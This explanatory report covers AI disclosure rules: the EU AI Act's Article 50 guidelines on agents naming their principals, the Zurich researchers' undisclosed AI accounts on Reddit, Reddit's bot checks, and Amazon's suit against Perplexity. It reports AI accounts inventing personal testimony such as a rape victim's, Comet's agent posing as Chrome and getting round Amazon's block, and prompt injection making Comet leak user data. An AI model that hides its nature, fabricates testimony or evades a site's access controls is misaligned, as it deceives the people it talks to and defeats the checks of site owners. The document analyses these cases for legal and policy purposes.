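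The European Commission's cover note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), said that the Commission had approved the July text of the Guidelines only as a draft and that they would apply once it had formally adopted them in all languages. By 5 November their web page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), described them as adopted and offered 23 language versions. Adoption does not make them binding. A regulator that fined a company for leaving out a principal would have to base the fine on Article 50 itself, and the Court of Justice of the EU, which has the last word on what the Act means, could reject the fine.

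### A name, a role or a pseudonym

Paragraph 31 does not specify what an agent must reveal about the person it acts for. Suppose an agent is calling fertility clinics for a patient named Anna Weber. If it follows only the Article, it says that it is an AI and asks about prices.

If the paragraph requires a name, the agent must open by saying it is an AI calling for Anna Weber. Article 50(5) requires disclosure by the first interaction, so the clinic hears her name before she learns what treatment costs. If the agent compares five clinics, she will never attend at least four of them, yet all five will know she asked about fertility treatment. A provider might reply that the deadline covers only what Article 50(1) requires, and let the agent withhold her name until it books an appointment.

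Stating only the person's role would reveal much less. The agent could say that it is calling for someone who is considering treatment, which the receptionist would have guessed from the questions. She would learn that a person had delegated the call, but the clinic would have nobody to pursue if the agent booked ten appointments and canceled them all.

A pseudonym allows more accountability. If an agent calls for "client 4471" of a named booking company, the clinic can complain to the company, which knows who client 4471 is. To stop clinics from linking Anna's calls, the company would have to give her a new number for each clinic.

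Another passage of the Guidelines supports the looser readings. It covers AI-written text that is exempt from a labelling duty because someone has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. For this exemption, the European Commission asks for "identity and contact details", but it accepts the details of a function, presumably such as "the editor", instead of a named person. It would be odd to require a patient enquiring about prices to disclose more than a publisher must.

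Data protection law supports the same conclusion. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may process only the personal data that is necessary for its purpose, a principle known as data minimisation. An AI agent can tell a receptionist that she is speaking to a machine, or get a price quote, without giving anyone's name, but it probably needs a name to make a booking. The GDPR gives extra protection to health data, and a name attached to a call to a fertility clinic may well count as health data. A company can sometimes justify disclosure by a legal obligation, but non-binding guidelines do not create one. The Guidelines leave data protection law intact, although paragraph 31 does not mention minimisation.

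Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, applies data minimisation to agents in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), its guidance for organisations that use them to process personal data. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the guidance is particularly demanding on minimisation and warns that an agent's call to an external tool may in practice be a partial disclosure with its own legal relevance. Mondaq's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective* lists filtering and pseudonymisation among the methods the guidance recommends. By the same reasoning, giving Anna's name to a stranger at a clinic is certainly a disclosure.

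A large booking company also risks a larger fine, at least on paper, by naming Anna needlessly than by leaving her out. The GDPR's maximum fine for breaching its basic principles is €20 million or 4 percent of turnover, which is more than the AI Act's maximum for breaching Article 50.

### Political accounts, reporters and buyers

The choice of reading matters most for speech. The Guidelines list bots on social networks among the systems that Article 50(1) covers if they can interact directly with people. Someone who writes about local politics under a pseudonym might let an agent run the account and answer readers. If the agent had to give her legal name, every reader would learn who she is, the same kind of information that the newspaper in *Standard Verlagsgesellschaft* had kept from its readers, and no court would first have weighed her anonymity against competing interests. If a pseudonym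 is enough, the account name already provides it, and the agent only has to add that it is an AI.

A reporter who suspects that a letting agency turns away callers on housing benefit might have an AI agent ring it with a series of invented enquiries. Disclosing that the caller is an AI may spoil the test, since the staff may treat a machine differently. Disclosing that it acts for a newspaper, or just for a "journalist", certainly would. The test has a chance of working only if the reporter can use a pseudonym. Article 50 has no exception for journalism, so she will have to make the calls herself unless her provider takes the narrow view of the principal rule.

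Disclosure can also put the person the agent contacts at risk. If the reporter's agent emails a civil servant who may have documents to leak, and the message names the newspaper, the name ends up on the ministry's mail server. Data minimisation helps less here than it helped Anna, because the GDPR protects people, not companies, and the principal may be the newspaper. The reporter would do better to rely on freedom of expression and the protection of sources.

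Principal disclosure is much easier to defend for a company's purchasing agent. A supplier that receives a request for 2,000 office chairs wants to know who will pay for them, and the buyer will have to identify itself before anyone signs. Naming the company reveals little about any individual, and the agent need not name the employee who instructed it. But businesses sometimes have lawful reasons to hide an interest, such as when they are buying neighbouring plots of land and expect the price to rise if sellers find out. German law lets a commission merchant buy goods in its own name for a client whom the seller never meets. Requiring software that does the same job to name the client would be strange, and paragraph 31 gives no reason for doing so.

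If the supplier also uses an agent, the two agents may settle the order themselves. Article 50(1) does not cover exchanges between machines whose outputs are not meant to reach a person. But if the supplier's agent passes the offer to a sales clerk for approval, the rule may apply after all because of paragraph 31's language on chains of agents.

### The exceptions

A provider does not have to disclose that a system is an AI if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. Paragraph 45 limits this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". The European Commission reasons that people find it increasingly hard to recognise an AI, partly because of avatars, humanlike writing and "the general anonymity of interactions online". It thus treats human anonymity as a reason to apply the disclosure duty more strictly. People can know that chatbots exist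 without being able to recognise one. The exception covers coding tools sold only to professional developers and computer-controlled characters in a single-player game, but not a help-desk chatbot open to the public.

The exception works badly for disclosing whom an agent acts for. A caller with an unmistakably robotic voice might be exempt from all of Article 50(1), and so would not have to reveal whom it represents, even though the receptionist cannot tell that from the voice.

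Systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime are also exempt, provided that the law protects other people's rights. The Guidelines' example is an AI undercover agent. If a law authorises it, a police force may therefore investigate the letting agency for a crime using an agent that does not disclose that it is an AI, but the reporter may not use one. Police chatbots that take crime reports from the public must still disclose what they are.

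Under paragraph 21, the Act does not cover AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Researchers can therefore test whether people can tell a speaking AI from a human without telling them which one they are hearing, though research ethics and data protection law still apply. The exclusion might not have covered the undisclosed AI accounts that researchers ran on Reddit if those accounts used general commercial models. Once researchers release an excluded system for another purpose, it must disclose that it is an AI.

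The Act exempts people from a deployer's obligations when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons, but this helps them less than it appears to because Article 50(1) binds providers. Anna has no duty to the clinic under the Article, yet her agent will still say it is an AI because its provider had to build it that way. If she assembles an agent herself from open-source parts and runs it on her laptop, she may count as its provider, since the Act also covers systems that people put into service for their own use, though it seems very unlikely that an authority would pursue her.

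### Messages that a person sends

Article 50(1) applies only when the AI interacts with people directly. Paragraph 30 excludes customer service workers who use an AI tool to help with replies, and people who pass on AI output to others. If Anna had her agent draft an email to the clinic, then read it and sent it herself from an address that does not contain her name, she would not have to disclose the AI or her identity. The man who pasted chatbot comments about rent control into a website would not have to notify anyone under Article 50(1) either, and SB 1001 also does not cover him.

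This exclusion protects people who want help with their writing, but it could also let others avoid disclosure by putting a person between the AI and its audience. The May draft had no safeguard against that. In July the European Commission added that "the mere possibility for humans to intervene or review" should not be used to avoid disclosure, so a support centre cannot escape the duty just by giving a supervisor a stop button. Where a service mixes AI replies with human ones, it must disclose the AI replies unless people have "properly reviewed and sent" them as the main interlocutors.

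Paragraph 30 does not specify how much reading is proper. For AI-written articles, the Commission requires someone who knows the subject to examine the substance deliberately, and does not accept a quick grammar check. A regulator might apply that standard to messages. It would catch a worker who approves 600 replies an hour, if the regulator could inspect the company's records. A recipient sees only a human name at the bottom of a message and can't tell how carefully that person read it. This benefits human fronts, people who lend their names or accounts to machines.

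### Attestations from a digital wallet

When an agent says it acts for Anna, the listener has only that statement to rely on. In paragraph 36 the Commission suggests that agents disclose their AI identity "to the extent feasible in a verifiable manner". A footnote proposes that EU Digital Identity Wallets, apps that hold official identity data and other signed statements, could carry "electronic attestations of attributes" for agents. It also mentions European Business Wallets, a proposed equivalent for companies. The May draft already contained this idea, so it predates the principal rule.

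An attestation might work roughly as follows, though the footnote does not describe a procedure. Anna approves a signed statement that a particular agent may book medical appointments for her until the end of the month. The agent presents the statement to the clinic's booking system, which checks the signature and the expiry date. The clinic then knows that a real client authorised the agent, and a stolen or invented authorisation would fail the check. For the purchasing agent, the statement could include a spending limit.

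None of this requires the statement to include Anna's name. The EU regulation that created the wallets provides for pseudonyms, and organisations that accept a wallet may not refuse a pseudonym unless EU or national law requires identification. As long as paragraph 31 is only guidance, these rules seem to let Anna's agent prove its authority without naming her. If a statute required agents to name their principals, a clinic could insist on her name. But the footnote refers to "identifying AI agents" and verifying their identity and authorisations, and does not mention pseudonyms. Developers who follow it without reading the wallet regulation may well include the principal's name.

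An attestation also cannot replace the spoken notice. Under the Guidelines, a machine-readable mark is not enough on its own if people cannot perceive it, and a receptionist on the phone cannot check a digital signature by ear.

### Labels on content

Two other duties in Article 50 apply to what an AI produces, whoever delivers it. Article 50(2) requires providers to put detectable, machine-readable marks in synthetic text, images, audio and video. Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. These marks and labels show that an AI made or altered the content, but they need not identify anyone. The man with the rent-control comments might paste in text that carries an invisible mark, even though he has no duty under Article 50(1).

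Under the text rule, a publisher can leave out the label if someone has properly reviewed the text and holds editorial responsibility, but the Commission then expects the responsible person or function to be publicly identifiable. The anonymous author of a paid newsletter can therefore leave out the label by publishing contact details for "the editor", or include the label and publish no details.

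The labelling rules became looser for private individuals after the consultation. Under the May draft, someone who posted a deepfake of the local mayor to criticise council policy would have had to label it. The July text drops that example and lists deepfakes that people share on social media in a personal capacity as exempt.

### Enforcement since August

National market surveillance authorities supervise most systems' compliance with Article 50(1), but the Commission's AI Office is responsible when the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. A national regulator will therefore deal with the clinic's complaint if Anna's booking company uses another firm's model, and the AI Office will deal with it if she uses an AI laboratory's own agent.

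The first enforcement steps concerned other parts of the Act. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reported that on 1 September the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies about safety, security and copyright. In October, Euronews described incidents at AI laboratories as the first real test of the rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). No authority appears to have announced a case under Article 50(1) by early December, let alone one about an agent that withheld its principal's name. Providers of existing generative systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, but providers of agents had no transition period and have had to choose between a name, a role and a pseudonym without a ruling to guide them.

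## Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit and the checks that followed

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted undisclosed AI comments on Change My View, a Reddit debate forum that already banned such comments. The forum's moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025. California's SB 1001 would probably not have covered the accounts, because they were apparently not used to sell anything or campaign in an election. Over the following year, Reddit decided to ask some accounts for proof that a person was behind them instead of relying on declarations alone.

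### Thirty-four accounts

On Change My View, which has almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider. The researchers used deltas to measure persuasion.

Their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a largely automatic process. Software first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third condition used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the software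 generated 16 candidate replies, and a model chose between them in a knockout tournament. One of the accounts posted the winning reply after a random delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

The researchers later disclosed 34 accounts, according to *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* (Alpert and Adams, 2025). The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments. Some of the accounts used invented identities. *META* (2025), the CMV Mod Team's post to the forum, lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. One account described in detail how a 22-year-old woman had targeted "him" when he was 15.

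The profiling separately damaged users' anonymity. Most people on Reddit write under pseudonyms, and the researchers' software used each poster's history to guess their ethnicity and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* published the instructions to the profiling model, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. An AI label on the replies would not have revealed the profiling to posters.

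### Deltas and their limits

Personalised replies received a delta 18 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 13 to 25), generic replies 17 percent (12 to 23), and replies from the specially trained model 9 percent (5 to 14). Ordinary users' replies received one about 3 percent of the time. The intervals for personalised and generic replies overlap almost completely, so the experiment gives no real evidence that profiling made the replies more persuasive.

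The comparison with people is weaker than the comparison among the AI conditions because the researchers randomised which kind of AI reply a post received but did not randomly assign people to write competing replies. The programmer Willison (2025) pointed out that the result might only show that debaters who can make up personal stories do better than debaters who stick to the truth. To test this, the study would have needed people who were allowed to invent a past or an AI that was not, and it had neither. The AI also posted only the best of 16 attempts, while a person may post their first.

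The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers only 478 because the researchers excluded posts that were no longer on the forum. This could have biased the reported rates in either direction. They would be too high, for example, if posters who had changed their minds were less likely to delete their posts. A delta shows that someone publicly conceded a point, but nobody checked whether the new opinion lasted. Alpert and Adams add that some of the posters may themselves have been AI.

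For disclosure rules, the experiment's most important gap is that none of its three conditions labeled the accounts as AI. It shows that undisclosed AI accounts could win deltas at a high rate, but not how many fewer they would have won with a label.

The draft also reports that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, but users who suspected it may have kept quiet. The forum's Rule 3 seems to discourage calling other commenters fake, since the moderators had to explain that it didn't apply to discussion of the accounts they had exposed. Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, and a spokesperson told Research Live, for *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that it had identified most of them before the researchers came forward. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) is therefore wrong that nobody caught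 them, although 13 accounts were still active when the moderators published their list.

### Consent

In April 2024 the researchers had asked a university ethics committee to review four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". Its non-binding advice was that the researchers should justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. According to the moderators, the researchers switched from the values-based arguments the committee had authorised to personalised ones without consulting it again.

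The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the study was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They had a point about feasibility, because nobody can study undisclosed AI with labelled accounts. But they could have asked the moderators, who say they would have refused, or recruited volunteers who agreed in advance to some deception. OpenAI had tested its models without deceiving anyone by using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, though this method is less realistic.

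Critics objected mainly to the lack of consent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Samia Hurst, a member of Switzerland's national commission on biomedical ethics, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that researchers must inform participants of risks, even low ones.

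The university initially told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate, though it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. After the moderators' post, the researchers apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers had used software to reduce the anonymity of the people they studied. The university withheld the researchers' own names for privacy reasons, and the moderators removed comments that speculated about who they were.

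### Telling a person from a machine

The users of Change My View might not have recognised the accounts as AI even if they had been looking for them. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which participants talked for five minutes with either a person or a machine. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time, real people 67 percent, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 22 percent.

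Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) used a harder version of the test, in which participants from two separate populations talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then chose which was the human. They chose GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time when it had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, 56 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. They chose GPT-4o, a baseline, 21 percent of the time, no better than ELIZA.

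These models are now well behind the best available, and five minutes is short. Members of a small forum who have known each other for years would probably do better. But each comparison had exactly one human in it, so in the 73 percent of cases where participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human, they also judged a real person to be the machine. Readers who try to expose bots by instinct will accuse many people as well.

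### What a label changes

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) tested whether disclosure makes AI-written messages less persuasive. About 1,600 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies that were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or left unlabeled. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 94.6 percent believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

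Earlier findings were more mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a controlled experiment in which people found identical arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI, particularly when the alternative was a human expert. In other experiments, disclosure made little difference once the AI had matched its message to the recipient's personality. Labelling may still have a small effect on persuasion, but lawmakers have little evidence that it would neutralise political bots.

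This seems to conflict with the steep fall in sales that Luo and colleagues found when chatbots identified themselves early. The results may differ because those customers could end the conversation, while the people in the survey were given a message to read and rate. If so, a label mostly affects whether people keep listening, and has much less effect on whether an argument persuades those who do.

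The effect of an AI label probably also depends on the kind of message. Someone can weigh an argument about public policy without caring who wrote it. But a label on the account that claimed to have survived statutory rape would have shown that its testimony was invented, because an AI could not have had that experience. Gallegos and colleagues tested policy messages, so their result provides little evidence about how labels affect fabricated personal testimony.

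Disclosure also lets people make an informed choice about whom to talk to, which has value even if the messages are just as persuasive and people end up with the same opinions. A poster on Change My View may spend an evening answering a stranger because she thinks the stranger is a person. She might find a bot's argument excellent and still not want to give it her evening or tell it about her divorce. Alpert and Adams argue that we can ask a human what they want and assess their motives, but that we can't do this with a program.

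Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum's members would still trust that they weren't engaging with bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias called the experiment unethical but defended public-interest research done openly. The loss of trust harms anonymous people most. A named doctor can point to a hospital's website, but a pseudonymous survivor of abuse has only her story, and readers now know that a machine can produce a similar one.

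### Name tags for bots, checks for suspects

In May 2025 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the company would use outside services to verify that users were human. The details came on 25 March 2026 in a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026).

Accounts that use automation in permitted ways now carry an "[App]" label, which developers can get by registering their bots with Reddit. Readers learn from the label only that an account uses automation, while Reddit may also learn who operates it. A person's account can also be given the label. Huffman acknowledged the difficulty with moderators who run a script for repetitive chores but write all their own comments, because their accounts might look automated.

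Reddit may require unlabeled accounts that show signs of automation, such as very fast posting, to confirm that a human is behind them, and may restrict those that fail. According to Biometric Update, Huffman wrote that this would be rare and was "not sitewide human verification". The first method is a passkey, a login key that the user unlocks on a phone or computer, for example with Apple's Face ID. Reddit concedes that a passkey shows only that a human probably did something. It cannot show that two accounts belong to two people, so one researcher could approve the prompts for all 34 accounts.

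World ID, a personhood credential from the company that scans irises with a device called the Orb, is meant to prove that someone is a distinct individual without revealing their name. Huffman said the internet needs services like this. He called government ID checks the "least secure, least private, and least preferred" method and said Reddit would use them only where the law requires, naming Britain and Australia.

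Huffman also said that Reddit wants to confirm that a person exists, "not who that person is", according to TechSpot. The company promised that no system it uses will reveal a user's real identity to Reddit, or the username and activity to the outside verifier. If that holds, neither company alone could link a pseudonymous account to a real person. This is better than the file in the Stratton mayor's office, but it depends on both companies building the system as described, which users can't easily check.

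The policy does not forbid people to post AI-written text. Individual forums can ban it, as Change My View does, but Reddit itself asks only whether an account has a human holder. Novaknown concludes that the Zurich accounts would have passed, because a researcher stood behind each one. They surely would have passed a passkey check. World ID would have been a greater obstacle if Reddit had used it to limit how many accounts one person can verify. But Reddit would have had to suspect the accounts first, and replies that arrived after ten minutes or more would not have looked unusually fast.

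Users' objections were mostly about mistakes and misuse. Several said they would leave if Reddit ever made ID checks mandatory. One woman said she lost her Instagram account after the platform wrongly flagged it as automated. She sent videos of herself but did not get the account back, and she found no human to appeal to. Others noticed that Reddit plans to treat users' reports, and even comments that call an account a bot, as evidence. They feared that opponents would use this to trigger checks on people with minority views, much as EFF had predicted of California's first draft in 2018. Huffman's post did not describe specific safeguards.

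Before the announcement, Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian wrote that something had to be done about fake content but that he did not know "how to sell face-scanning to redditors". Neowin's *Reddit is considering using FaceID and passkeys to prove you're a human* (2026) reproduces his post.

The figures Reddit has released provide little information about undisclosed AI accounts or the checks. It removes an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, but was doing so long before the new policy. In July 2026 it reported that its systems were stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments daily. Exposure to spam had fallen by 20 percent. Social Media Today describes this as a fall over a year, while *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (Chen, 2026) describes it as a fall since the previous quarter. Reddit does not appear to have published how many accounts it has asked to verify, or how many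 of those belonged to people.

### How many people a good detector flags

A hypothetical example illustrates what that missing number could be. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, 5 percent of them bots, and its detector catches 90 percent of the bots but wrongly flags 2 percent of the humans.

The detector flags 45,000 of the 50,000 bots. It also wrongly flags 2 percent of the 950,000 humans, which is 19,000 people. The platform therefore asks 64,000 accounts to prove they are human, and about 30 percent of them are. The share is this high, even though the detector is right about 98 percent of humans, because humans far outnumber bots.

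The share depends heavily on how common bots are. If bots make up 1 percent of accounts and the detector is equally good, it flags 9,000 bots and 19,800 humans, so more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts belong to humans. A platform that drives out bots will therefore subject humans to a growing share of its checks unless it also adjusts its detector.

For most of the 19,000 people wrongly flagged, a passkey check would take a few seconds. But these errors are more likely to hit the groups EFF worried about in California, including users of privacy tools, many of whom have the most to fear from a check. If one in ten of the 19,000 refused or could not complete it, the platform would restrict 1,900 people, while the 5,000 bots it missed would keep posting, along with any flagged bot whose owner was willing to pass the check with a fingerprint.

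A platform can reduce the harm by flagging fewer accounts. If it wrongly flagged only half a percent of humans and still caught 90 percent of bots, it would flag 4,750 people, just under a tenth of all flagged accounts. But a stricter threshold usually lets more bots through. Reddit's promise that checks will be rare suggests that it accepts missing some more bots, but without published error rates nobody outside the company can tell how many.

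### An account to read

On 29 October 2026 Huffman announced that Reddit will move to a mainly logged-in service, starting with tests in some markets outside the United States. This change affects far more people than the checks do, since nearly 59 percent of Reddit's daily users in the third quarter were logged out (Oberoi, 2026, *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it*). The homepage will stay open to logged-out users (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*), so Slashdot's headline, *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026), slightly overstates the change. Huffman gave unauthorised scraping and automated traffic as a key reason for the move.

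People can still log in under a pseudonym without revealing their names. But they lose some privacy, because Reddit can connect a logged-in person's visits to different forums much more reliably. They lose it because of software that scrapes the site.

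## Whether an agent must announce itself to a website: Amazon v. Perplexity and the Stealth Bot bill

Reddit is closing much of its site to logged-out visitors, partly to keep out software that copies its pages. Amazon and many news publishers want visiting software to identify itself. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an assistant that did not identify itself, and lost an important appeal the following August. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would make such identification a federal requirement. The software's notices would go to a website's servers, where a person might never read them, unlike the notices in California's and the EU's rules, which are for people.

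### How a website tells its visitors apart

When a browser requests a page, it sends a line of text called a user-agent string, which usually names the browser, its version and the operating system. A site can use the string to send a phone the mobile version of a page, or to block an unwanted crawler, a program that collects content from page to page. But nobody verifies the string, and a programmer can change it in seconds. Chrome's string includes the names "Mozilla" and "Safari" because browser makers long ago copied their rivals' names so that sites would not refuse their users. The string is easy to fake, which is one reason engineers have proposed that agents sign their traffic cryptographically.

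Some browsers imitate others to protect their users. Brave, a privacy browser that shares Chrome's underlying code, sends Chrome's user-agent string because an unusual one makes its users easier to track.

An agent inside someone's own browser is much harder to spot than a crawler in a company's data centre, which a website can often identify by its internet address or speed. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed in the Amazon case, explains how Perplexity's browser, Comet, works. When a shopper asks Comet's Assistant to find the cheapest 24-pack of toilet paper, the browser on her computer requests Amazon's pages and sends a cookie, a string of characters by which Amazon recognises her account. The Assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, where AI models choose the next step and send back an instruction for the Assistant to carry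 out in her browser.

Amazon therefore receives requests from her computer, with her cookie. The blog Educated Guesswork points out that the agent uses the same links, buttons and forms as she would, so it works whether or not the site's owner wants it to. If the user-agent string also matches Chrome's, Amazon has little except the pattern of clicks to distinguish the agent from her.

### From the demand letter to the injunction

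In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba traced the dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. This could make it hard for those customers to return goods. According to Kaba, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had agreed on terms. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's agent in customers' accounts, identified as Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked the agent. Kaba wrote that Perplexity released a version that got around the block within 24 hours.

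In a letter dated 31 October 2025, Kaba gave Perplexity until 3 November to comply. Amazon sued on 4 November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and its Californian equivalent. The CFAA prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It carries criminal penalties and lets some victims sue.

Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the principle behind it is that an AI agent may break the law if it keeps entering users' accounts after the site has barred such agents, even with the user's permission. The precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit held in that case that a platform could revoke a third party's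 access even though users had willingly given the third party their passwords.

The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it on the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", according to a news report reposted by Stockopedia. He suggested that one could see the user as handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers.

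### "A tool, not a person"

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction (No. 26-1444). Judge Milan Smith's opinion rejected the key analogy. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, which covers people and companies. The court said the Assistant, no matter how advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

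That left open who was using the tool, since Perplexity also counts as "whoever". The court decided it was the shopper. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the decisive fact was that her browser, not Perplexity's servers, exchanged data with Amazon. The court distinguished *Power Ventures* as a case about authorisation, in which the judges had assumed that the company itself accessed Facebook. It found *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) more helpful. In that case, a court had declined to treat a browser extension as accessing Meta's servers when it collected data already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant was more active than that extension, but Perplexity's servers likewise had no direct contact with the site.

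The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading could make people criminals merely for using an AI-assisted browser.

The result depends heavily on where the browser runs. If Perplexity ran it in its own data centre, as some companies do with their agents, the shopper could place the same order, but Perplexity's computers would contact Amazon's instead of the shopper's doing so. Ropes & Gray warn developers that this design might lead to a different ruling. Even in Comet, Perplexity's servers choose the clicks, so Tung's analogy had some basis.

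The reasoning is less convincing on the California claim. The state's statute defines access to include instructing a computer or causing input to it, and Perplexity's servers arguably cause input to Amazon's servers whenever they tell the Assistant to click. McCarthy, who welcomed the ruling, notes that the state law is broader. The court said the question was still who was "accessing or causing the access", and gave the same answer.

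### What Amazon can still do

The judges limited their holding to "access" under the computer-crime laws on the facts before them, and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They did not hold that an agent may hide from a website, or decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, for example for trespass. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

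Those terms already require agents to identify themselves, and breaking such contracts can be expensive. Ropes & Gray cite *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*. The Ninth Circuit held that collecting data from public pages was not access "without authorization", but the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

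In this case, the terms also bind the shopper. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog carried McCarthy's post, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, since the court said they are the ones who access the site. They probably face little criminal risk, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not break the CFAA by using access they already have for an improper purpose. Amazon could more plausibly close a shopper's account or sue her for breach of contract, though suing customers could drive them away.

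On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to the petition as quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The decision concerned only the preliminary injunction, so the lawsuit continues in the district court.

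### Why a shop wants to know

In his letter, Kaba gives several reasons for wanting agents to identify themselves. An agent may miss the best price or delivery option, or fail to offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Amazon staff must also spend time tracing agents that hide their identity. His security argument is stronger. An attacker can plant instructions that an agent follows in a web page or link, and Kaba cites reports that researchers made Comet reveal users' data in this way. A shop that knows an agent is buying can ask the customer to confirm the order, or block a version of the agent with a known flaw.

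Amazon also compares Comet with food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal openly with the restaurants and airlines they buy from. Perplexity instead compares it with an employee. In a blog post quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*, the company wrote that a user's agent "has exactly the same permissions you have" and is therefore unlike a crawler or bot. The post also argued that an assistant must be indistinguishable from its user, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon sues Perplexity over its Comet browser* (2025).

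Neither comparison fits perfectly. Comet differs from a travel agency, which has its own dealings with an airline, because it works inside an account that the shopper opened. It also differs from an employee who runs errands for one household, because it sends screenshots of the store's pages to Perplexity, which serves many other users.

Identification matters to both companies because it would let Amazon refuse the agent. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the shop, so it would have blocked Comet if the browser's user-agent string had identified the agent. Perplexity replied that companies "have no right to discriminate against users" based on their choice of AI, Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported. It also accused Amazon of wanting shoppers to see advertisements, which an agent can ignore. Amazon disputes that motive, according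 to FindLaw (2026). Semafor's *Perplexity cries bully over Amazon's legal threats* notes that Amazon is building similar shopping tools, which gives it a commercial interest in the dispute regardless.

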